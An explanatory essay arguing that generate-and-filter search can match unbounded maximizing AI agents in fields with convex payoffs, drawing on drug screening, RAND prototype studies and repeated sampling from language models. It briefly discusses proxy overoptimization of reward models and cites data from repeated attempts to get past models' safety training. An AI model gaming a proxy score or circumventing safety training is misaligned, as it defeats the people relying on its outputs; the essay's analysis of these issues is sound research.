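# Generate-and-filter search as a substitute for maximizing agents where payoffs are convex

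## Convex payoffs and the case for maximizing agents

Generate-and-filter search finds rare, very good results by producing many candidates, scoring them on a test, and keeping the ones that score best. Drug companies use it on chemicals, air forces have used it on aircraft prototypes, and programmers now use it on the output of language models. People often argue that in fields where the best result earns far more than a good one, competition will favour AI agents that maximize some quantity without limit. Such an agent never has enough, so its users cannot count on it to stop acquiring resources or taking risks. If a search made of many limited attempts finds equally good results at a similar price, those fields can do without such agents.

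The HIV drug maraviroc began with a generate-and-filter search. In late 1996, a team at Pfizer set out to block CCR5, a protein on human immune cells that most strains of HIV need to enter those cells. The Scientist reports that the team ran about a million compounds from Pfizer's library through an automated test and got dozens of hits. The library was the generator, which produces the candidates; in other searches, the generator may be a language model, a mutation rule or a team of engineers. The test was the filter, which scores candidates and selects among them. Every generator has a proposal distribution, the probabilities with which it produces each possible candidate, and a filter can only select from the candidates its generator produces.

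Pfizer wanted a safe pill that suppresses HIV in patients. That was the true value, meaning what the user of a search wants. The biologists filtered compounds by a proxy score, which measured how a compound affected the binding of one of the body's own signalling molecules to CCR5. They used this proxy because nobody then had an assay for the step that matters, the binding of a viral protein to CCR5, and developing one would have taken another year or more. The gap between the proxy score and the true value was wide, since the two structures that the chemists took forward had no detectable effect on the virus.

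The drug itself was not in the library either. Over two and a half years the chemists made and tested about 965 relatives of those two structures. They added filters as they went, including a test of whether cells carrying viral proteins could fuse with cells carrying human ones, and a test for binding to a heart channel that their leading compound turned out to block. This phase resembles cumulative selection, in which each of many rounds starts from the winners of the last. Pfizer's version was not pure, because maraviroc descends from a compound that the chemists had earlier rejected for lacking antiviral activity and returned to with what they had since learned. *Maraviroc* (Van Der Ryst, 2015), an account by a member of the development team, dates the choice of the clinical candidate to December 2000 and American approval to August 2007. Three compounds from other companies, aimed at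 the same protein, failed in clinical trials because of toxicity, according to *CCR5 and HIV Infection, a View from Brussels*.

How hard a filter selects also matters. Optimization pressure is how far selection shifts results from what the generator would produce without it. Keeping the single best scorer in a million applies far more pressure than keeping the better half of a library. Under heavy pressure, the proxy score may keep rising while the true value falls, which is called overoptimization. In medicinal chemistry, for example, greasy molecules can appear to bind a protein in water without any real fit to it, so they may do well in a binding test, but the body then breaks them down and gets rid of them. A chemist who took the strongest apparent binder would risk selecting for grease. A quantilizer limits the pressure by picking at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution,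 ranked by score, instead of taking the maximum. With q at one in 10,000 and a library of a million, it would pick at random from the best hundred.

### What a convex payoff rewards

A payoff is convex when each further point of performance adds more to the reward than the last. Suppose the reward is the square of a performance score. Raising the score from 4 to 5 increases the reward by 9, from 16 to 25, while raising it from 9 to 10 increases the reward by 19. Suppose also that one research team always scores 5 and earns 25. A second team scores 2 half of the time and 8 the other half, so its average score is also 5, but it earns either 4 or 64, for an average of 34. The first team would have to score about 5.8 every time to earn as much.

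The general rule is Jensen's inequality. For a convex payoff f and an uncertain performance X, with E standing for the average over all possible outcomes,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

In words, the average reward is at least as large as the reward for average performance. With the squared payoff, the difference is the variance of X, the usual measure of spread (34 = 25 + 9). A field with this payoff therefore rewards a higher average and, separately, a wider spread.

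Taleb (2012), in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, identifies the right to discard results as a source of convexity. A researcher who keeps a result x when it is positive and drops it otherwise receives max(x, 0), which is convex even where the market pays in proportion to x. An even gamble between +3 and −3 is worth 0 on average to someone who must accept both outcomes and 1.5 to someone who can refuse the loss. Raising the stakes to ±10 increases the second value to 5. Any filter that can recognize a failure supplies this option, but the option is valuable only while failures do little harm. Taleb points out that errors also crash planes, and a filter cannot undo harm that a candidate does before anyone tests it.

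Taleb advises dividing a budget over as many small trials as possible. The economist F. M. Scherer pays more attention to cost. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), he simulated research projects as darts thrown at a board of 100 payoffs and found that the number of throws worth making fell as each throw became more expensive.

There is good evidence that a small share of innovations earns most of the profit. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of all profits in the samples studied. He illustrates this with dartboards whose payoffs follow the long-tailed lognormal distribution that he finds typical of high technology. The average payoff was $7,032, while the largest on each board averaged $334,532, nearly half the board's total. Skewed earnings are weaker evidence than they look for a convex payoff in the strict sense, since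 earnings would be just as skewed if buyers paid in proportion to quality and quality itself were very uneven. The difference matters little for the argument about agents, because either way most of the money is in the upper tail, the small share of results far above the rest.

### The argument in four premises

A maximizing agent is a system that chooses its own actions over time so as to make some quantity as large as it can. An unbounded goal is one for which more is always better, with no level of success, budget or deadline at which the system stops. The argument that some fields will favour agents with such goals runs as follows, the last premise serving as its conclusion:

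1. Some valuable fields have convex payoffs.
2. These fields pay for results in the upper tail.
3. Only agents that maximize without limit reach the upper tail.
4. So competition in these fields favours such agents.

Scherer's figures give reasonable support to premises 1 and 2 in commercial innovation, but they do not carry over to every valuable activity. Taleb gives the example of air travel, where the payoff is concave. Uncertainty there causes delays and added costs with no matching gain, so more spread lowers the average payoff.

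Generate-and-filter search challenges premise 3. Jensen's inequality applies regardless of where the spread comes from. A generator with a wide proposal distribution, paired with a filter that discards the failures, can produce results from the tail even when each attempt is directed only at its own completion. According to Scherer, Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for lamp filaments, and DuPont's chemists made 81 polyamides in 1934, five of which they took further on the way to nylon. Taleb adds the first antimicrobial drugs, which Gerhard Domagk and others found by trying hundreds of dyes with little understanding of the biology. These cases show that "only" in premise 3 is too strong, but because they are all successes, we cannot infer from them how many equally patient searches found nothing.

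A defender of the argument can rely on a weaker premise. Competition would still favour maximizing agents if they reached the tail more often, or at lower cost, than a search by many attempts. The comparison then depends on how much the best of n draws improves as n grows, what each candidate costs to make and test, and how well the filter's score tracks the true value. It is further complicated because DuPont and Pfizer were themselves seeking profit, and people disagree about whether a generator, a filter and whoever runs them together count as a maximizer.

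### Four properties inside one phrase

"Agents that maximize without limit" runs together four properties that can occur apart.

A system acts over many steps when it carries out a sequence in which early actions prepare for later ones. A laboratory robot that follows a fixed protocol of two hundred pipetting steps does this, though it doesn't respond to results or compare options, and it stops when the protocol ends.

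Adapting to feedback means changing course based on results. A thermostat switches the heating on and off as the room cools and warms, but it doesn't plan a sequence of actions, and above its set temperature more heat is worse.

Maximizing a score means taking the highest-scoring option available. A program that ranks a hundred finished essays and returns the top one does this in a single step, choosing from a fixed list. Scoring does not change the essays, and the program stops after returning one.

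An unbounded goal can exist without any of the other three properties. For example, a charity that leaves a collection box on a counter for good would always welcome more coins and has set no total at which it will remove the box, but the box doesn't plan, adjust or choose anything. An unbounded goal is harmless enough on its own. The worry about AI agents arises when one system combines it with the other three properties and is competent enough to act on them.

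The maraviroc project differed in combining years of constant adaptation with a bounded goal. After nine months of puzzling over why their compounds bound CCR5 but did not stop the virus, the scientists learned that adding one chemical group changed the protein's shape in the way they needed. They pushed some scores up, but they traded binding strength against absorption and safety, and for greasiness they sought an acceptable range. They also stopped searching. Tony Wood, who led the chemistry, said of the compound they put forward for clinical trials, "It was good enough soon enough." Here a bounded goal was compatible with a result in the upper tail, which counts against the "without limit" in premise 3. The case gives less support for dropping feedback as well, because screening a million compounds had not produced a drug without it.

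### Parallel development at RAND

Economists studied the choice between many attempts and one well-planned attempt long before it concerned AI. Richard Nelson worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied development policy for the US Air Force. His paper *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) built a mathematical model around one of RAND's main conclusions, that it may be most efficient to run several projects side by side in the early, cheaper stages of a programme. He thought the case was clearest when the technical advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. RAND also describes a bolder option, in which several systems are fully developed and tested before the production contract is awarded.

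The advice came from experience with forecasts. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson 1959) reports that RAND's researchers found that cost estimates based on paper designs of military equipment were often wrong by a factor of five or more. It also reports that the more successful projects had explored and tested several alternatives early.

A numerical example from Nelson (1961), which Scherer retells, shows the mechanism. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and tests then reveal whether the design is good (probability 0.4) or poor (probability 0.6). Finishing a good design costs a further $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing a poor one costs a further $100 million and takes another 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one, and a poor one otherwise. The table gives the resulting averages, and its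 last column adds Nelson's charge of $1 million per month of development.

| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Cost ($ million) | Time (months) | Cost including time ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 at once | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 at once | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 at once | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to 3, one after another | 78% | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

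Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. If time is also given a monetary value, three are best. Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option in the last row, which is to build one prototype and then another only if the first disappoints. That plan costs the least money but takes the longest. Scherer also found that the case for working in sequence is stronger when lessons from earlier projects improve later ones, which is the advantage one would claim for an adaptive agent.

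The atomic bomb was the favourite illustration. In May 1942 five methods of producing fissionable material looked about equally promising, and James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously." According to Nelson, electromagnetic separation had seemed relatively unpromising early on but was the first to yield useful amounts, while gaseous diffusion, the early favourite, did not do so until after the war. Scherer instead reports that the methods changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943, and that electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion together produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. On either account, committing early to a single method would have been reckless.

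Ellerman's *Parallel Experimentation* recommends parallel attempts for people who know they can't reliably identify the best approach. Someone who can identify it has good reason to put everything into it, so a capable enough planner would have less need for parallel attempts.

In two current forms of the idea, computers generate the candidates. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Evolutionary program search alters existing computer programs, scores the results, and uses the best to produce the next batch.

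## How much the best of many tries gains

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest of these searches to analyse, because the draws are independent and come from the same proposal distribution. The calculations below assume a perfect filter, which always keeps the candidate with the highest true value. Real filters fall short of this. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a flawed reward model (a neural network trained to score answers) to choose among answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers per problem. With a perfect filter, more draws never make the result worse, so the calculated gains are the most that selection could deliver.

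### Why the tail decides

If n candidates have independent scores from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last one drawn sets a new record with probability 1/n. The hundredth draw therefore has a 1% chance of setting a record, whatever the distribution. But the margin by which a new record beats the old one depends on the distribution's upper tail.

In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of a score above x is e^(−x). A new record beats the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was. The n-th draw therefore adds 1/n to the expected best score, which comes to

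1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

This sum is the n-th harmonic number, and for large n it is close to ln n + 0.58.

In a normal distribution, the margin by which a new record beats the old one shrinks as the record rises. A draw that beats a record 2 standard deviations above the mean exceeds it by 0.37 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.23 for a record 4 above the mean. The expected best of n draws is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. This approximation is too high for practical values of n. For a thousand draws it gives 3.72, but the correct figure is 3.24.

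A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail. The chance of a score above x is x^(−a) for x of 1 or more, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Here the margins grow in proportion to the record. With a = 2, a new record is on average twice the old one. The expected best of n draws is approximately

n^(1/a) × Γ(1 − 1/a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first factor is the score that one draw in n exceeds. The second allows for the occasional enormous winner, which raises the average above that level. With a = 2 the whole expression equals √(πn), or about 1.77 times the square root of n. When a is 1 or less the average is infinite and the formula no longer applies.

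| Draws | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (a = 2, minimum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 14.39 | 1,772 |

Going from 1,000 draws to a million raises the best normal score by half, nearly doubles the best exponential score, and multiplies the best Pareto score by 32. When scores are normally distributed, improving the generator is often better than drawing more, since raising its mean by one standard deviation helps as much as going from 1,000 draws to about 50,000.

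Plant breeders have run into these diminishing returns. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, modelled research as draws from an exponential distribution, after studying the history of sugarcane breeding. A station in Barbados that selected seedlings from random crossings released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 the breeders began a second programme, in which they chose the parents for desired traits. Over the next decade, its first five successful varieties needed an average of 1,800 seedlings each, and the next nine needed 2,700 each. The older programme, still running at the same station, needed 13,000 seedlings per success.

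The second programme shifted the distribution towards better plants. Breeders can also widen it. Evenson and Kislev give the example of the International Rice Research Institute, which collected 15,000 rice varieties to draw on. A wide spread also suits companies choosing new products, since they can discard the failures. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich write in *The Best Idea* that an organization would usually prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 100 merely good ones.

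### The best number of draws

If draws were free and the filter were perfect, it would always be worth drawing again. Suppose instead that each draw costs 0.01, that quality X is exponential with mean 1, and that the buyer pays X for the best candidate. The n-th draw adds 1/n to the expected payoff, so it covers its cost as long as 1/n is at least 0.01. The best number of draws is therefore 100, which together cost 1 and bring in 5.19 on average, for a profit of 4.19.

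Now let the buyer pay e^(X/2), a convex payoff. The payoff exceeds y exactly when X exceeds 2 ln y, and the probability of that is e^(−2 ln y), or y^(−2). Payoffs therefore follow a Pareto distribution with a = 2, although quality is still exponential. The candidate with the highest quality also earns the highest payoff, so the expected profit from n draws is about

√(πn) − 0.01n.

One more draw adds about √π/(2√n) to the payoff. Setting that equal to the 0.01 cost of a draw gives √n = 50√π, so n = 2,500π, or about 7,850. The search now costs 78.5 and yields about 157, so the draws cost half the payoff.

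The convex payoff made it worth drawing nearly 79 times as many candidates, even though the extra draws raise the expected quality of the best one only from 5.19 to 9.55, because the payoff rises so steeply over that range. As long as draws cost something and a is greater than 1, the search is still finite and its user can work out the budget before the first draw.

A user who can examine each candidate before paying for the next can do better by setting a target. With the payoff X, one more draw improves on a current best of y by e^(−y) on average. This gain falls below the cost of 0.01 once y passes 4.6, so the user should stop at the first candidate above 4.6. The search still takes 100 draws on average, but the expected profit rises from 4.19 to 4.61. With the convex payoff, the target is a payoff of 100, the search takes 10,000 draws on average, and the expected profit rises from 78.5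 to 100. Evenson and Kislev derive a similar condition for ending a research project, and describe a technology that has reached that point as exhausted. So even a user who cares only about expected profit should stop at some level of success. The drawback is that making the draws one after another takes time, as in Nelson's example of the fighter prototypes.

Dahan and Mendelson worked out the general case for product development. In *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001), a developer tests several designs in parallel, pays for each test, and keeps the most profitable design. They assumed that profits follow an extreme-value distribution. *Testing Extreme Value Conditions* traces the link between these distributions and maxima to a theorem that Fisher and Tippett published in 1928. If the maximum of independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges to a distribution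 other than a single fixed value as the number of draws grows, that distribution must be an extreme-value distribution. The family covers tails that end at a fixed limit, thin tails such as those of the normal and exponential, and heavy tails such as that of the Pareto.

Let b be the scale of the profit distribution, meaning how widely profits vary, and c the cost of a test. De Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, give Dahan and Mendelson's results for the best number of tests. For a thin tail it is

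b/c,

and for a heavy tail it is

[b × Γ(1 − 1/a) / (a × c)]^(a/(a − 1)).

With b = 1 and c = 0.01, the first formula gives the 100 draws of the example above, and the second, with a = 2, gives 7,850. Under these formulas, halving the cost of a test in the thin-tailed case doubles the number of tests and leaves total spending unchanged. In the heavy-tailed case with a = 2, it quadruples the number of tests and doubles total spending.

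The heavy-tailed formula is very sensitive to a. With the same scale and cost, the best number of draws is about 910 if a is 2.5 and about 5.7 million if a is 1.5. The value of a is hard to estimate because extreme results are scarce in any data set. De Treville and colleagues cite a warning by Silverberg and Verspagen that a lognormal curve, the shape Scherer found typical of high technology, often fits such data best overall but understates the tail. A developer could therefore fit most of the data well and still choose a search budget that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. If a were 1 or less, the formula would give no finite budget, but this would imply an infinite average payoff, which no actual buyer could pay.

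De Treville and colleagues studied a European venture-capital firm that received 3,631 proposals over 11 years, evaluated about 700 of them, and invested in 35. It turned away another 66 that had looked interesting because its staff had no time to evaluate them. Under the heavy-tailed model, multiplying the number of evaluated deals by k multiplies the expected value of the chosen portfolio by k^(1/a). With a = 2.5, they calculated that evaluating 9 percent more deals would make the portfolio 3.5 percent more valuable. On an average venture-capital portfolio of $151 million, that is about $5 million, which they considered more than enough to pay for the extra staff. The estimate is rough, because they took the value of a from the returns on companies that had gone public, and it is unclear from the firm's records whether the 66 deals were as promising as the others.

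### Candidates that resemble one another

The formulas so far assume independent draws, but candidates from one generator often share strengths and faults. To see the effect, suppose that scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that any two candidates' scores have correlation ρ. Each score then consists of a part common to all the candidates and a part of its own:

score = √ρ × common part + √(1 − ρ) × own part.

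Both parts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Selection cannot improve the common part, because it is the same for every candidate. The expected gain therefore comes only from the second term and equals the gain from independent draws multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

If the draws have a correlation of 0.5, the best of a thousand gains 2.29 standard deviations, about as much as the best of 56 independent draws. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of a million gains 1.54, the same as the best of ten independent draws.

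Correlation would also weaken the case for parallel prototypes. The chance that two of Nelson's prototypes include a good one is 64 percent only if their outcomes are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both design teams rely on the same mistaken theory of airflow, the chance falls to 52 percent. The Air Force would do better to hire teams with different theories, even if it had to accept a slightly worse second team.

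### When success is rare

Some tasks have only two outcomes. A proof is valid or invalid, and a key opens a lock or doesn't. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In language model research, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of problems, is called coverage or pass@n. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1/1,000, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after a thousand attempts and 95 percent after three thousand. The number of attempts needed for a likely success is generally a small multiple of 1/p.

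This makes sampling useless when p is tiny. A random guess at a twelve-digit code has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, so a million guesses would succeed about one time in a million. An even chance of success would take 690 billion guesses, which would cost $6.9 billion at one cent each. Each guess has an expected value of a trillionth of the prize, so guessing would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded $10 billion.

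The lock is a perfect filter in this example, so a better filter would not help. The searcher needs a generator that gives the right answer a higher probability. One way to raise that probability is to learn between tries. If the lock confirmed each digit separately, the searcher could open it within 120 guesses. A defender of maximizing agents can therefore point to results that are too improbable for any feasible number of independent draws, but an agent could not reach them either unless its choices raised p.

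### Repeated sampling from language models

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) examines how small p is in practice on five sets of problems. GSM8K and the harder MATH contain math problems stated in words, MiniF2F-MATH contains statements to prove in the formal language Lean, and CodeContests contains competitive programming problems. For these four sets, the researchers drew 10,000 independent answers per problem from two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model. The fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, contains real bug reports and requests from software projects, and for this set they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct for up to 250 attempts per problem.

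Coverage rose on all five sets. Brown and colleagues also tested some small models, which made some of the sharpest gains. Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. On MATH, Pythia-160M went from 0.27 percent to 57 percent. On the word problems, a correct final answer counted as a success, so some successes could have been lucky guesses. To check, the researchers read 105 correct GSM8K answers from the smaller Llama model and found valid reasoning in more than 90 percent of them.

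On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent for a total of $10.80. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51.

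These models are long out of date, so the experiment is now more useful for the shape of its curves than for its scores. The tests that defined success also picked out the successful attempts, so a user could match the 56 percent only by having equally good tests in advance. For 11.3 percent of the problems, the tests gave inconsistent verdicts on the same code, although Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing those problems. Each attempt was a whole session in which the model explored and edited a codebase over many steps, so the result supports running many bounded agents in parallel rather than replacing agents with single guesses.

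More draws did not always compensate for a weaker generator. When Brown and colleagues gave the two Llama models equal computation, the smaller one had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH because it could make more attempts, but the larger one was almost always the better choice on CodeContests. Eight Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Failing 10,000 times on a problem is consistent with a success rate of either zero or one in 100,000, so we don't know whether a larger budget would have helped. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that success probabilities on hard problems can be extremely small, which makes estimates of coverage uncertain.

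The curves had an unexpected shape. By the formula for coverage, the failure rate on any one problem should shrink exponentially as attempts accumulate. Yet Brown and colleagues found that coverage over a whole set often fitted a much slower curve,

log(coverage) ≈ −A × k^(−b),

where k is the number of attempts and A and b are positive constants. Once coverage is high, this means that the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of k. If b is 0.3, for example, halving that share takes about ten times as many attempts.

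*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced the slow curve to differences in difficulty between problems. If the success rates of a set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after n attempts at each is 1/(n + 1), or about 1 percent after a hundred attempts. If every problem instead had the average success rate of one half, the failure rate after a hundred attempts would be less than 1 in 10^30. In the evenly spread set, almost all of the remaining failures come from the few problems with very low success rates.

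They checked this explanation on Pythia's answers to 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average over all of them followed the slower curve. They also proved that, for large k, the curve has exponent b only if the number of problems with success rate near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is small. One model was an exception in a second data set, which recorded repeated attempts to get past models' safety training. Every prompt succeeded against that model within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard cases, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

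Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that when problems differ in difficulty, putting a model's average success rate into the coverage formula always overestimates coverage from repeated sampling. For two or more attempts, the failure rate (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over unequal problems is higher than its value at the average p. They also show that coverage can't rise above the share of problems for which p is greater than zero, however many attempts the user makes.

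More recent measurements suggest that better generators benefit more from repetition. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that coverage on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, again follows a power law in the number of attempts. The curve is steeper for models trained with more computation, so a tenfold increase in attempts removes a larger share of their failures. Brown and colleagues had found similar slopes for models of the same family, but the stronger models started further along the curve. If the newer pattern holds more widely, training a better generator and drawing more samples from it are complements, and a weak model would fall further behind a strong one as both made more attempts.

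## How filter accuracy limits what screening finds

Drug screening is a good case for studying filter errors, because candidates go through several tests in turn and the later ones show how often the earlier ones were wrong. In high-throughput screening, robots test a library of compounds against a protein or living cells. According to *vScreenML v2.0*, traditional biochemical screens are limited to about 2 million compounds. Libraries in which every molecule carries an identifying strand of DNA can hold a billion, because chemists test all the molecules in one pool. But many apparent hits do nothing when chemists remake them without the DNA, in some cases because the strand was helping the molecule bind.

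A screen begins with a primary assay, which has to be cheap and so often tests each compound only once. *High-throughput LacZ/CPRG assay for identifying Gram-negative envelope-targeting antibiotics* screened 3,840 compounds using a test in which a colour change points to damage to the outer envelope of bacteria. Compounds that raised the signal by at least 25 percent counted as hits. There were 42 hits after three hours and another 30 after overnight incubation. Known antibiotics made up 90 percent of the hits, which suggests that the assay was detecting what it was meant to detect.

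Chemists next retest the hits to confirm them, usually at several concentrations, and look for ways a compound could have produced a false signal. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested 241 compounds against AmpC, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin-like antibiotics. They first tested each compound at three concentrations, with three measurements at each, and then tested 28 of the inhibitors at 8 to 12 concentrations. They also checked ten potent inhibitors for clumping, a common source of false positives. Compounds that pass confirmation go on to tests in cells, then animals, then patients. Each stage costs more per candidate than the one before, so fewer candidates can reach it.

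### The selection formula

Assume that the proxy score and the true value both follow normal distributions, and that the average true value rises in a straight line with the score. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for a useless one, and let σ be the standard deviation of the true value. With the score measured in standard deviations from its mean, a candidate's true value differs from the average by

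σ × (ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × remainder).

The remainder covers everything about the candidate that the filter misses. It averages 0 whatever the score, so choosing a high scorer improves only the first term. For the best scorer of n independent candidates, this gives

expected true gain = ρ × σ × expected maximum of n draws,

where the last factor is the expected best of n standard normal draws, as in the previous section. The table shows the gain when σ is 1.

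| Candidates | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 4.86 |

The gain from screening is proportional to the filter's correlation with true value, but it grows very slowly with the number of candidates. At a correlation of 0.5, screening a million candidates yields a gain of 2.43 standard deviations, which a perfect filter would reach with about 80. With 10,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the gain from 1.93 to 2.31. Getting the same improvement from a larger library would take about 300,000 candidates.

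A weak filter loses a larger share of the payoff when the payoff is convex. If a candidate with true value T earns e^T, the best of 10,000 earns about 50 on average. The top scorer under a filter whose scores have a 0.5 correlation with true value earns about 10, a fifth as much, although its true value is on average half as far above the mean as the best candidate's.

### The optimizer's curse

The highest score usually overstates that candidate's true value, even when the filter is unbiased (its errors average zero for every candidate). The top-scoring candidate is likely to be good, but error is also likely to have raised its score. In the extreme case of a library of 100 inert compounds, every true value is zero, yet the highest score will be about 2.5 if the errors have a standard deviation of 1. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

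In the example of a million candidates, an unbiased filter with a correlation of 0.5 has errors with three times the variance of the true values. On average, the winner scores 9.7 and is worth 2.4. A user who treated the score as the true value would expect four times the actual gain.

The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average before using it. Under these assumptions the right factor is ρ², or one quarter here. Shrinking doesn't change the ranking when the filter is equally accurate for every candidate, but it can when some measurements are more accurate than others. A compound that scores 6 on a quick assay with a factor of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.5. One that scores 3 on a careful assay with a factor of 0.75 has an expected value of 2.25, so it is the better choice.

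Retesting the winner also corrects for luck. The second reading has an independent error, so it averages 2.4, and chemists should expect most hits to look weaker on a retest. But repeating an assay doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Pfizer's first two structures did bind CCR5, and more binding tests would not have revealed that they left the virus unharmed. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) distinguishes reliability, which is how consistent repeated measurements are, from predictive validity, which is how well a test ranks candidates by what matters later.

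For example, suppose binding correlates at 0.6 with benefit to patients, and half the variance in a single measurement of binding is noise. One measurement then correlates with benefit at 0.42, and the average of four correlates at 0.54. No number of repeats can raise the correlation above 0.6.

### A better test or a bigger library

Scannell and Bosley built a model of drug research to compare the value of better tests with the value of testing more candidates. In its simplest form, each candidate has a score on a test and a value on some final standard, such as regulatory approval. The two are jointly normal, and their correlation is the test's predictive validity. A candidate passes if its score exceeds one threshold, and it is a real success if its final value exceeds a second threshold. A larger library allows a stricter first threshold, because someone who needs one candidate can select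 the top 1% of a hundred compounds or the top 0.1% of a thousand. The model gives the share of passing candidates that are real successes.

They ran it for libraries in which one candidate in 100 would succeed and for others in which one in 100,000 would. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the share of real successes more than a tenfold increase in throughput did. In some cases, it could offset a hundredfold drop in throughput. When the correlation was very low, even several orders of magnitude more throughput made almost no difference.

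The selection formula gives similar results. If one candidate in a hundred would succeed, the top scorer of 10,000 is a real success about 32 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.5, and about 49 percent of the time at 0.6. Reaching 49 percent with the correlation still at 0.5 takes about 300,000 candidates. Throughput matters more when the test is already good and successes are very rare, as Scannell and Bosley also found. Their result is therefore a reason to improve poor tests first, but not to keep libraries small once the tests are good. They got mostly similar results with other distributions, so the result does not depend entirely on assuming normal ones.

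*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, discusses why companies find this correlation hard to manage. Telling 0.7 from 0.5 with confidence takes hundreds of candidates whose final outcomes are known. Only a tiny fraction of candidates reach patients, and those have all passed the earlier tests, so nobody learns how the rejects would have done. Throughput and unit cost are easy to measure, and Scannell and colleagues suspect that companies have sometimes sacrificed test accuracy to improve them.

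Their clearest example is the search for antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, scientists tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about 10 million compounds against single bacterial proteins, but these screens were less productive than the earlier ones. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because seventy years separate the two periods and the later chemists needed drugs that improved on the existing ones. Hepatitis C is a cleaner case. Work on drugs that act directly on the virus was impractical until scientists found a way to make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells, which gave chemists a usable filter.

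Scannell and Bosley also suggest why poor tests stay in use. A test that predicts well leads to good drugs, which leaves less reason to search for more drugs of that kind. Researchers then move to diseases without good tests, where they keep using bad ones because they have nothing better. If this hypothesis is right, the average filter could get worse even while each individual technology improves.

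### Rare successes and second filters

When successes are rare, a small error rate is enough to fill a hit list with false positives. If 100 compounds in a library of a million work, an assay that detects 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will produce a hit list with 90 real successes and 9,999 false positives. Fewer than one hit in a hundred is real, although the assay classifies 99 percent of compounds correctly.

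Scannell and Bosley track the ratio of good to bad candidates as it changes through the stages. Each stage multiplies the ratio by

(share of good candidates that pass) ÷ (share of bad candidates that pass).

In this example the factor is 0.9/0.01, or 90. A second assay with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, multiplies the ratio of real to false successes by 90 again. It leaves 81 real successes and 100 false ones, so 45 percent of the list is real. A third such assay leaves about 73 real successes and one false one. Each stage also loses some good compounds, and after the third, about 27 of the original 100 are gone.

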